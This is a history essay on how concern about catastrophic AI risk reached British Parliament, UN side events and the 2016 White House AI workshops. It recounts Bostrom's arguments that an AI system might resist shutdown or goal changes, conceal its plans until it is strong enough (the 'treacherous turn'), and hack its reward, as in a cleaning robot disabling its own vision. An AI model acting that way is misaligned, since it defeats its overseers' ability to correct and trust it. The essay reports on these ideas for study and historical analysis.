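# How AI Risk First Reached Government Policymakers, 2014–2018

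## AI risk in 2014 and the ways outsiders reach governments

AI risk is the danger that advanced AI systems act against human interests on a catastrophic scale. The term does not cover job losses, biased decisions or harm to privacy. In early 2014 the people who worried about it most belonged to a few research institutes and online forums. Over the next four years the subject reached both Houses of the UK Parliament, White House reports and an interview with a sitting US president. The people who brought it there included professors, people who had learned about it in the communities that first worked on it, and people who were already famous.

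### The argument of "Superintelligence"

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* made the fullest case in those years for taking AI risk seriously. Oxford University Press published it in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Its author, Nick Bostrom, is a Swedish philosopher who then directed a research institute at Oxford. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Bostrom expected superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, to follow AGI, perhaps quickly.

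Neither existed in 2014. In an interview for Oxford University Press, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the AI of the time as mostly specialised systems that played chess, transcribed speech or ranked search results. His only evidence on timing was a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century. The argument is therefore conditional. If people build such a system, it will pursue its goal, which will probably differ from what they want, and its ability will make the mistake hard to correct.

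Bostrom had laid the groundwork two years earlier in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper that presents two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so a system could be superb at working out how to reach its goal, even if that goal was only to count grains of sand. The thesis answers the natural objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see what is right. Bostrom grants for the sake of argument that moral facts exist and that anyone who fully grasped them would act on them. Even so, a system could plan brilliantly but lack whatever ability it needs to grasp them.

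The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many different systems would probably adopt them. If a future goal is more likely to come about with a system running than switched off, a system that plans well will try to stay on, even without any fear of death. Its current goal also gives it a reason to prevent people from rewriting that goal, because it would then stop working towards it. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, extended the point to resources. Even a machine built to prove a mathematical conjecture could use the materials that people live on.

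Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and it might use the atoms in their bodies as raw material. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported that Bostrom devised the example to show flaws in how people picture superintelligence, mainly their habit of imagining a very clever human.

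The argument for catastrophe depends on a claim beyond the two theses, that people will probably specify a superintelligence's goal badly. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, and a superintelligence with a kind goal is possible too. Bostrom argued that for most final goals, a system capable enough to achieve them fully would destroy nearly everything people value, and that nobody yet knew how to write down a goal that avoided this.

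Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, argued that developers might not notice an error in a system's goal in time to fix it, because of what he called the treacherous turn. His example was a system whose goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". While the system is weak, it can please the sponsor only by giving useful answers and earning money, so it behaves better as it becomes more capable. Once it can put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, it has a far more reliable way to satisfy the goal as written. If it is not yet strong enough to get away with this, it may hide the plan until it is. Engineers who had watched years of steady improvement would have concluded that smarter systems are safer, and their data would have supported that conclusion until the system's behaviour changed.

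Critics could point out that existing machines were intelligent only in narrow ways and that forecasts of human-level AI had been failing since the 1960s. The argument also assumed a single agent that pursues a fixed goal without limit. Eric Drexler, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, attacked that assumption in a 2019 report, arguing that engineers and companies were more likely to build collections of AI services than one agent with its own goals. The theory was also hard to test, because it held that a machine could behave well in tests and still cause disaster. Officials in 2014 had no accident statistics or agreed body of experts to consult, so much depended on who was making the argument.

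### Five organisations

Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he founded at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a writer and philanthropist whose gift also created what became the Oxford Martin School. FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), is the most detailed history available, though Sandberg joined the institute in 2006 and warns readers that the account is not unbiased. Between 2005 and 2016 the school supplied 60% of FHI's funding, the reinsurer Amlin 20%, and private donors the other 20%. In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential), and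 the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*.

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, started the group blog Overcoming Bias with the institute's support. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists Bostrom, Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the blog's early contributors. The forum LessWrong grew out of the blog and opened in February 2009 with FHI as sponsor. It became the main meeting place of the rationalist community, people who study how to reason better and often discuss AI.

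Yudkowsky had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in January 2013. The institute was originally meant to speed up the development of AI, but Yudkowsky came to think that the result could be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on that danger. It had no university host and relied on donations, including money from the investor Peter Thiel for a series of public conferences. It had close ties with FHI. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote *Why We Need Friendly AI* with Bostrom, was MIRI's executive director.

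Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded by Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; Huw Price, a professor of philosophy; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CSER's *About us* describes its aim as steering some of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and "the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence", towards humanity's survival. The physicist Stephen Hawking joined as an adviser. But the first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, so throughout 2014 the centre consisted mainly of its well-known founders and advisers and a manager on loan from FHI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to his *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a donation from Tallinn paid for part of his time, and Muehlhauser had offered help from MIRI's volunteers.

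The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in the Boston area in March 2014. Tallinn was again a founder, with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI focused on conferences, open letters and grants. Elon Musk gave $10 million for its research programme in 2015. About $7 million of that went to 37 projects in the first round, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million.

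The Global Priorities Project was the only one of the five bodies that existed mainly to advise on policy. FHI ran it with the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that shared FHI's office. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. The philosophers Toby Ord, of FHI, and William MacAskill did much to start it. The project studied how governments should set priorities and handle unprecedented technological risks.

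These organisations shared staff, authors and a donor. Tallinn helped to found two of the five and gave money to at least two more. An official who heard the same view from Oxford, Cambridge and an American non-profit might reasonably have taken this as three independent opinions, but the agreement was weaker evidence than that.

### Professors, community members and celebrities

Academic standing is authority that comes from a university post, publications or recognition within a discipline. Its great advantage is that a stranger can check it quickly. The founders of CSER sought it openly, and Ó hÉigeartaigh told LessWrong readers that money from respected academic funders "probably looks more reputable" than money from a centre's own organisers. At first CSER failed to win such funding. Its application to the European Research Council was turned down at a late stage, and one to the Arts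 and Humanities Research Council also failed. At Oxford, according to Sandberg, FHI's early researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant subjects, to pay the bills.

Community-trained people learned about AI risk in the rationalist or effective altruist communities, or in organisations those communities founded. They often knew the arguments in more depth than a computer science professor did, but this training barely shows on a CV. They also knew one another, which helps when a job opens or a speaker drops out.

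Politicians already know public figures by name. Hawking and Musk both warned about AI in public in 2014, and newspapers reported the warnings because the two men were famous, though neither had made a career in AI research.

One person can draw on all of these sources of authority. Bostrom was a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty, led an institute that had helped to start LessWrong, and wrote a book that reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of science bestsellers for August 2014. Rees had been president of the Royal Society and had sat in the House of Lords since 2005, so he could speak in Parliament without an invitation. Yudkowsky came closest to relying on a single source, since he had great influence in the community but no university post. Working out which source of authority got someone like Bostrom a government hearing requires knowing more than that he was invited.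 It helps to know which title the hosts listed him under, who introduced him, and whether anyone with the same knowledge but without the title got in.

### Routes into government

A select committee of the UK Parliament investigates a subject and reports on it. In the Commons, MPs elect the members, who then choose their own inquiries. The Lords can also set up a committee for about a year to examine a single question. Both kinds publish a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. Far fewer people give oral evidence. The committee chooses these witnesses, usually from a list its staff drafted. Staff with a few weeks to find witnesses on an unfamiliar subject will tend to look for professors, companies and recognised institutes. The committee then publishes a report, and the government by convention replies within two months, though it may reject every recommendation.

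An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of members of both Houses. It has no official powers, and ministers don't have to reply to it. Its officers choose the speakers, often together with an outside organisation that does the group's paperwork. A few people with a cause and some time can therefore find willing parliamentarians, offer to run the group and get a say in who speaks to it. This gives them contact with legislators but no formal power over policy.

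A US agency can publish a request for information (RFI), which lists questions and invites anyone to send written comments by a deadline. Officials then decide which comments to read closely and which to use. An agency must respond to significant comments when it makes a binding regulation, but it has no such duty when it issues an RFI. A submission to an RFI therefore shows that someone wrote to the government, but not that officials studied or used what they wrote.

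The organiser of an expert workshop, whether an official or an outside body, invites the participants and usually writes the summary, which may matter more than the discussion. The Global Priorities Project held a workshop with Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs that led to the 2017 report *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*. A little-known researcher can spend a day at a workshop with officials who would never have called that person as a witness.

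The last route is to become an official. Agency managers fill most posts, political leaders fill some, and US agencies can also borrow staff from universities for a limited term. Getting hired depends partly on formal qualifications and partly on having heard of the vacancy. Officials can commission studies, write questions for an RFI and suggest names for a workshop, so they can decide who else gets a hearing.

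### Attention, access, uptake and effect

Outsiders influence government in four stages. Officials first notice the subject (attention), then hear a particular person on it (access). What that person says may then enter a document (uptake) and change a decision (effect).

Suppose a researcher warns that some AI systems may resist being switched off. If a minister reads the warning and mentions it to an adviser, it has received attention. If the adviser invites the researcher to the ministry, the researcher has gained access. If the ministry's technology strategy later includes a sentence about reliable shutdown, the warning has achieved uptake. It has an effect only if the ministry then does something it would not otherwise have done, such as refusing to buy any system that fails a shutdown test. The meeting is recorded in a diary and the strategy is public, but the effect is harder to establish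 because the ministry's own engineers might have asked for the test anyway.

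## First contacts in London and at the United Nations, 2014–2015

### The Lords hearing of 22 July 2014

In July 2014, the month *Superintelligence* came out in Britain, Bostrom gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on digital skills chaired by Baroness Morgan of Huyton. He appeared alongside Michael Gleaves of the Hartree Centre, a public supercomputing laboratory, and Kevin Baughan of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency.

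Morgan began by asking how digital technology would change society and work over the next five to fifteen years. According to the transcript from the House of Lords Select Committee on Digital Skills (2014), Bostrom separated two trends. He thought the first, more innovation of the familiar kind, was fairly predictable, but the speed of the second, progress in machine intelligence, was very uncertain. He said this progress would affect how many jobs machines could do in the shorter term, and that there were "even more profound issues" in the longer term, including computers that match humans in general intelligence.

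Morgan then asked how far policymakers understood the big change under way. "To a very small extent, I think," Bostrom replied. Her question was about digital change in general, so his answer is weaker evidence about AI risk than it seems when quoted alone. Bostrom added that policymakers had to concentrate on the short term, and that the peers probably knew more than he did about what their colleagues understood. The next peer to speak asked whether large companies should have a digital director on their boards.

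General intelligence came up again about halfway through the session, when the sociologist Lord Giddens asked Bostrom to say a little about his book. Bostrom answered that people rather than gorillas run the world because of slight differences between their brains, and that machines that surpassed people in general intelligence would be powerful for the same reason. He thought there was a fair probability of this happening by mid-century, or at least by 2100, though it could come much sooner or later. He said it would be the most important event in human history, with "enormous dangers", and that people would have to set up the initial conditions so that they could survive it.

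Giddens said he did not want to waste the committee's time and asked whether supercomputers would eliminate a whole range of jobs. Bostrom agreed that old jobs might disappear faster than usual. He added that, for anyone concerned with humanity's very long-term future, faster progress in computing might be a bad thing, because it would bring superintelligence closer and leave less time to prepare. This went against the purpose of the inquiry, but no peer asked him about it. Morgan thanked him and invited the other witnesses to comment, and Baughan talked about robots and driverless cars.

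At the end of the hearing, Lord Lucas asked each witness for one change the government should make. Bostrom proposed a programme to seek out bright young people abroad and bring them to Britain. He had described the danger from AI when a peer raised it, but he did not ask the committee to act on it.

### Automation as the way in

Parliament's notice of the hearing, *Is the UK ready for the technologies of the future?* (2014), listed Bostrom as director of Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. Bostrom brought up the Future of Humanity Institute when he introduced himself to the peers. The Oxford Martin School had put £1.2 million into the programme for 2012–2014, according to Sandberg, and the programme's best-known work was about automation, not superintelligence. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had developed a new way to judge which occupations machines could take over, and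 estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk. Sandberg calls the figure widely misunderstood. It describes jobs that machines might become technically able to do, and does not predict how many people will be out of work.

The committee probably invited Bostrom because of its interest in automation. Before the hearing, it announced questions about skills shortages, big data and inequality in the workforce. At the hearing, Lord Macdonald referred to earlier evidence about workers losing their jobs, and Giddens mentioned Frey. Bostrom directed the Oxford group working on these matters, so he was a natural choice of witness.

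Some evidence points the other way. Bostrom had not written the jobs estimate, and Giddens clearly knew about a book that had been on sale for only a few weeks. Committees do not usually publish their reasons for choosing a witness. Still, a professor who directs a programme on future technology is an easy choice for an inquiry into skills, while the director of an institute for the future of humanity would have been harder to explain. Bostrom was invited because of his academic standing, but to speak on a subject related to his own rather than on his own.

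### Two papers for officials

In September 2014 Bostrom and six colleagues put the argument about catastrophic technology into a twelve-page policy brief that officials could use. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) also carries the names of CSER, the Global Priorities Project and Bostrom's Oxford programme. Bostrom's co-authors included Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

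The brief treats AGI as one of four dangerous technologies, along with synthetic biology, geoengineering and distributed manufacturing (making goods, including weapons, without central factories). It compares them to nuclear weapons. Only six years passed between Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt and the bombing of Hiroshima, so a government that waited until a technology was nearly ready might act too late.

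The paper described two ways in which AGI could go wrong. One country or group might get far ahead and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or a system might take some unexpected and highly destructive action as a step toward completing its task. Only the second is AI risk, and it got one short paragraph. The summary on the cover mentioned only the advantage to a single country, so an official who read no further would have come away worried about an arms race.

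To show that the matter deserved money, the authors did a calculation:

- World output of $70 trillion a year, with no growth and a 3% discount rate, makes all future economic activity worth more than $2,000 trillion.
- A 10% chance of a technological catastrophe this century, spread evenly, is 0.1% a year.
- If a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of that value, the expected loss would be $2,000 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1, or $200 billion a year.

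The arithmetic is correct, but the 10% came from a survey of people at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, who were not a neutral sample. The 10% also covered all technologies together, so the calculation does not give a separate figure for AI.

Most of the proposals were ways to learn more about these dangers. A government could add them to its risk registers, pay scientists to report on hazards in their own fields, or commission an independent review like the one Nicholas Stern had led on the economics of climate change. The one proposal specific to AI was a subsidy for safe virtual environments for testing new systems. Such tests may be of limited use if Bostrom's own argument about the treacherous turn is right, since a system that is still weak may behave well only because it cannot yet resist its developers.

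The second paper, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), appeared in a more official publication. Sir Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, published his first themed annual report on 19 November 2014, with a companion volume of evidence by outside experts. The paper was Chapter 10 of that volume. It shares some sentences with the September brief but is much more careful with the evidence on AI.

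They began by arguing that technology is a greater danger than nature. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the probability of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, which is less than 2%. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. Humans have no comparable record of survival with technologies that are new or not yet built.

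For AI, Beckstead and Ord relied on a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited researchers in the field. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions by 2050, and an 8% chance that the result would be extremely bad for humanity. Beckstead and Ord noted that only 29 of the 100 had replied, that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting social consequences, and that predictions about AI had a mixed record. The September brief had presented very similar figures simply as what leading AI researchers believed.

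Beckstead and Ord also reported evidence against their own concern. In February 2009, about 20 leading researchers had met as a panel under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. A group within the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control was likely, and wanted scientists to reassure the public. Beckstead and Ord objected that the panel had included nobody who held these worries and had given no reasons for dismissing them. They concluded that nobody could rule out a real risk, and asked the government to investigate further and to include long-term AI in its horizon-scanning, the routine search for future threats and opportunities.

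This was a modest request, and the reasoning behind it holds up even if the survey is worth little. But Beckstead and Ord left a large gap in the chapter by discussing what experts thought about AI without explaining how a machine might cause a catastrophe. A civil servant could learn from it that some researchers were worried, but not why.

### How the chapter came about, and what officials made of it

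Walport chose the theme because he worried about too much caution. In the Government Office for Science's *GO-Science Annual Report 2013-14*, he warned that if the country misjudged the risks of new technologies, it might "needlessly miss out on valuable innovations". He then gathered chapters from established experts such as Stern and the statistician David Spiegelhalter.

Beckstead and Ord wrote their chapter by invitation, as Niel Bowerman, a physicist who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, confirmed in an online account, *Good policy ideas that won't happen (yet)*. It is not clear who suggested them. One possible link is the Oxford Martin School, whose director, Ian Goldin, wrote another chapter. The Oxford Martin School (2014) announced at the time that Ord held a fellowship in the programme that Bostrom directed. The invitation could also have resulted from the more than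 a dozen meetings that Bowerman's group had with policymakers over about a year. Walport's office listed Beckstead and Ord as Oxford research fellows, but they were also central figures in effective altruism, the movement that had arranged those meetings.

Walport and Craig (2014) responded to Beckstead and Ord's chapter in Walport's own report, *Innovation*. They cautioned readers about the "Pandora's box" argument, that a new technology may set off unforeseen events that threaten humanity. They accepted that the chapter described a real but "very narrow" class of risk, and agreed that governments must constantly scan the horizon for it. They also remarked that humans had opened Pandora's box when they discovered fire. Their response does not mention AI.

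So the chapter had some influence, in a general sentence about horizon-scanning. The cool reception stemmed from a deeper disagreement. Walport and Craig held that it makes no sense to ask whether a whole technology is good or bad, and that officials should judge specific uses. This works well for a nanoparticle in a household product but is hard to apply to AGI, which did not exist and would by definition have no single use. Bostrom and his co-authors had taken the opposite approach in September, asking governments to deal with unprecedented risks as a class.

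Bowerman's account of the meetings is useful because it mostly describes what failed. His group generated hundreds of policy ideas, and officials set aside nearly all of them because they cost money, upset voters or sounded strange. Disaster shelters, for example, were "too weird". The group also considered seeking a parliamentary inquiry into unprecedented technological risk, but dropped the idea because a select committee mainly compiles what its witnesses tell it, and experts on existential risk, even within FHI, disagreed about what should be done.

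Bowerman's group had little trouble getting meetings with senior civil servants and politicians, and according to him several departments circulated the September brief. Officials also accepted that there was a problem more readily than he expected. They then asked what to do about it, the question on which his group had "the least to say". The officials expected the group to bring an answer, so they did not start working on one themselves. Bowerman had good reason to present the year as a success, so his admission that the group arrived without workable proposals is credible.

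### Hawking, Musk and the open letter

While these papers circulated in Whitehall, famous people were taking the same message to a much larger audience. In May 2014 the *Independent* newspaper published an article by Hawking, Max Tegmark, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. SwissCognitive's *Experts Warn UN Panel About the Dangers of Artificial Superintelligence* (2017) describes the article as a warning about complacency over superintelligent machines. No one mentioned the article at the Lords hearing less than three months later.

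Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in early August and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He told an MIT symposium in October that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In the same answer, he said he was increasingly inclined to favour some national or international regulatory oversight, which was more than Bostrom had asked of the Lords. Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

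These statements made headlines but contained little that an official could act on. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, quotes Hawking's warning, then describes legislators and regulators who concentrated on immediate problems such as bias. Even so, MPs cited both Musk and Hawking in 2016.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released a much calmer open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. (The institute's website now dates it 28 October 2015.) The letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It calls for research to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, and states that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

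This wording allowed very different people to sign. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the leading researchers in modern machine learning, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Musk and Hawking also signed, as did Yudkowsky and several others from MIRI. Two other signatories, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had chaired the AAAI panel whose sceptical findings Beckstead and Ord had criticised two months earlier. The letter cites that panel as earlier work prompted by the same concern that AI should benefit society.

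The letter greatly helped anyone raising AI risk with a government, because from 2015 officials could look up a list of senior computer scientists who wanted work on keeping AI under control. In 2014 an official could still reasonably have thought that AI researchers regarded these worries as science fiction. But a signature showed only support for research, and people who thought catastrophe very unlikely could sign in good conscience. Within days of the letter, Musk gave FLI $10 million. Most of the first grants went to technical research of the kind the letter had called for, but $1.5 million went to Bostrom for a new research centre on AI policy.

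### A think tank event in London

Around the start of September 2015, Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank in London, held an event with CSER on the policy implications of AI. The Future of Life Institute republished the think tank's bulletin as *Policy Exchange* (2015) and dates both the event and the text to 1 September, though the bulletin itself gives the date only as "this week". The five speakers, all academics, were Huw Price, Russell, Bostrom, Osborne and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London.

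The event, part of the think tank's research on welfare and the workplace, again put jobs first. The bulletin opened with Osborne's suggestion that automation could make a third of British jobs obsolete. He put the share at high risk over the next few decades at 35% in Britain and 47% in the United States. He expected the most vulnerable workers to suffer most, and noted that only 0.5% of the US workforce worked in industries created in the 21st century.

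Russell then explained to policymakers how an AI system could become dangerous, which Beckstead and Ord had not done. A machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might turn the whole Earth into a supercomputer and prevent anyone from switching it off. He said such a machine was several conceptual breakthroughs away and highly unlikely within five to ten years. But he added that breakthroughs are hard to predict, recalling that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

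Russell compared the problem to global warming, where starting early improves the chance of a solution, and called for much more technical research. He did not propose a law or a regulator. The think tank's audience heard a clearer case than the Lords had, but the question officials had put to Bowerman's group still had no detailed answer.

### The United Nations, 7 October 2015

Five weeks later Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at a side event at UN headquarters in New York. Member states and agencies arrange side events alongside the General Assembly's official business. The hosts of this one were Georgia's mission to the UN and the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), which studies crime and security. Sandberg overstates the occasion when he writes that Bostrom was invited to address the 70th General Assembly.

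Sources also disagree on the date of the meeting. The organisers' page, UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), gives 7 October, as does the Future of Humanity Institute. Gizmodo Australia gives 14 October, the day Tegmark posted a note about the meeting, *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015).

Most of the meeting dealt with national plans for handling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. Georgia's ambassador, Kaha Imnadze, chaired a group of UN member states interested in the subject. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015), the audience was made up of political representatives from around the world. Tegmark began to speak almost two hours into the recording, and Bostrom followed twenty minutes later. The organisers wanted delegates to learn about the current and likely future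 abilities of AI and autonomous robots. Tegmark described his task as explaining "how to avoid AI risk".

The setting suited the argument better than a hearing on skills had, because people who plan for nuclear accidents and engineered diseases are used to thinking about unlikely but disastrous events. The speakers also did not have to begin by discussing jobs. Bostrom and Tegmark came as professors and heads of institutes. The Georgian mission and UNICRI could put them on a programme but could not commit other governments to anything.

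After the meeting, UNICRI helped organise a briefing on autonomous systems and AI in The Hague on 30 November, for countries that had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 7 December, Imnadze's group of states spoke of the need for greater international awareness of what AI and autonomous robots could do. UNICRI (2016) recorded that statement in a presentation, along with another General Assembly event in October 2016 and a new UNICRI centre on AI and robotics. Shortly before the centre opened in The Hague, IBTimes UK's *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute* described it as the UN's first to focus on AI.

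It is uncertain how much of this followed from the October talks. UNICRI had organised that meeting, so its staff were already interested in AI before Bostrom and Tegmark spoke. The centre also had a wider purpose than AI risk, which was to inform policymakers about the benefits and dangers of AI and robotics. It had no power to regulate either technology.

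## The White House inquiry and reports of 2016

### Why the White House took up AI

On 3 May 2016 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president, announced public workshops on AI, a committee of officials from across the government, and a public report planned for later that year. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, wrote the announcement and led the work. He was a Princeton computer scientist best known for research on computer security, and had been chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission.

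Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reproduces Felten's text. He wrote that breakthroughs after years of slow progress had brought momentum and investment to AI. He said AI would soon affect health care, education and transport, and that the government wanted to use it to improve its own services. AI also presented "complex policy challenges", including jobs, safety and regulation. Felten stressed that existing AI could do only narrow tasks and was nothing like human intelligence. He came closest to discussing AI risk when he wrote that AI systems can behave in surprising ways, which makes complex technology harder to predict and control.

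Felten did not name the breakthroughs. Seven weeks earlier, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The match probably made the announcement easier to justify, but it can't have been the only reason for it, because Felten had already come up with the idea of a conference on AI safety in 2015.

The evidence is better for jobs and data, which already worried the White House. The National Economic Council, which advises the president on the economy, co-hosted two of the workshops. Officials had published two reports on "big data" in 2014, and a third, on algorithms and civil rights, came out the same month as Felten's announcement. The AI report built on all three, and officials who had spent two years on biased data had good reason to look next at the systems that learn from it.

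Some people who worried about AI risk thought their own side had prompted the inquiry. In *White House announces a series of workshops on AI*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader asked what had sparked the government's interest. Another suggested Bostrom's book, the 2015 open letter and Musk's founding of the Future of Life Institute (Musk funded the institute's research but was not a founder). FedScoop, a news site about government technology, noted that the announcement followed public talk of an "apocalyptic threat". Both based the connection on timing. Advocacy may explain why OSTP devoted one workshop to safety and control, but so may Felten's background, since security researchers study systems that do things nobody intended.

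### Five workshops

OSTP planned four workshops and ended up with five, which is why sources disagree on the number. The extra one was a session at a summit for entrepreneurs in Palo Alto.

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | Social good | AAAI, Computing Community Consortium |
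| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic effects | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, opened the Seattle workshop by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later and that people should concentrate on jobs and privacy. When someone in the audience pressed him, he added that as software became more complex, it would behave unexpectedly more often. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, reports that other speakers also put near-term problems first.

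Conn argued that near-term problems were relevant to AGI. At the Washington workshop, Stephen Smith described traffic lights that anticipate traffic instead of reacting to it. Smith's group forgot to account for pedestrians in an early version. Engineers can easily correct a mistake like that in a traffic light, but Conn thought a similar omission in a much more capable system could kill people. Bostrom's argument about badly specified goals has the same structure, though the example gives no reason to think such a mistake would be harder to correct later.

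### Safety and control in Pittsburgh

The Pittsburgh workshop was the most relevant to AI risk, but its organisers had a practical reason for holding it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) stated that many technical leaders now saw doubts about safety as the main limit on the use of AI. The university's example was a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. The invitation did not mention superintelligence. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, reported for the university that William Scherlis, the organiser, wanted engineers to build safety into AI systems from the start, though "without too much compromise to functionality".

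The two-day event began with a technical workshop run by Carnegie Mellon on 27 June. OSTP co-hosted the public workshop on 28 June. The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists 17 speakers for the public day, from universities, companies and government agencies. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, who spoke on the technical day, was the only speaker on either day working at the time for an organisation concerned mainly with existential risk.

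Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, also spoke that day. He discussed ways to catch errors that a single model would miss, then called superintelligence the elephant in the room. He argued that scientists should respond to the public's fears and engage with the experts who shared them. He did not say whether he thought the fears were reasonable.

Mallah warned that a complex system may adopt intermediate aims, and that a slight mismatch between its values and human values could lead to a very bad outcome. Nobody asked him about this warning in the discussion that followed.

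Dario Amodei of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, covered many of the same problems in a way the audience found easier to accept. He described the long-term dangers as extreme versions of ordinary accidents. He thought it was too early to work on them directly and that the best preparation was to make current systems safe.

Amodei was summarising a paper that he and five co-authors had released on 21 June. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

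- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** People can't check everything the robot throws away, so it must learn from occasional feedback to bin sweet wrappers but keep phones.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out different ways of mopping, but should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
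- **Distributional shift.** Habits that work on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

These problems don't require superintelligence, but they get worse as a system becomes more capable. Bostrom's machine that puts electrodes in its sponsor's brain is doing much the same thing as a robot that turns off its camera. Four of the six authors worked at Google or the new research company OpenAI, and the other two were at Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Paul Christiano, had also done research with MIRI. An official could therefore cite the paper as work from leading companies and universities without judging the community where many of its ideas had developed.

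Other speakers thought safety mattered partly because accidents would frighten the public. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, warned that a few accidents could stop research that would save many lives. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically modified crops, which had largely failed in Europe after a public backlash. This concern gave people a reason to avoid anyone who talked about human extinction, even if their arguments were good. When a panel discussed the government's role, nobody would say that the government should regulate the design of AI systems.

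### The 161 responses

On 27 June OSTP also asked the public for written comments. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed eleven topics, the third of which was "the safety and control issues for AI". Anyone could reply by 22 July in up to 2,000 words. On 6 September Felten and his colleague Terah Lyons, who collected the comments, announced that OSTP had received 161 responses and published them all (Felten and Lyons, 2016).

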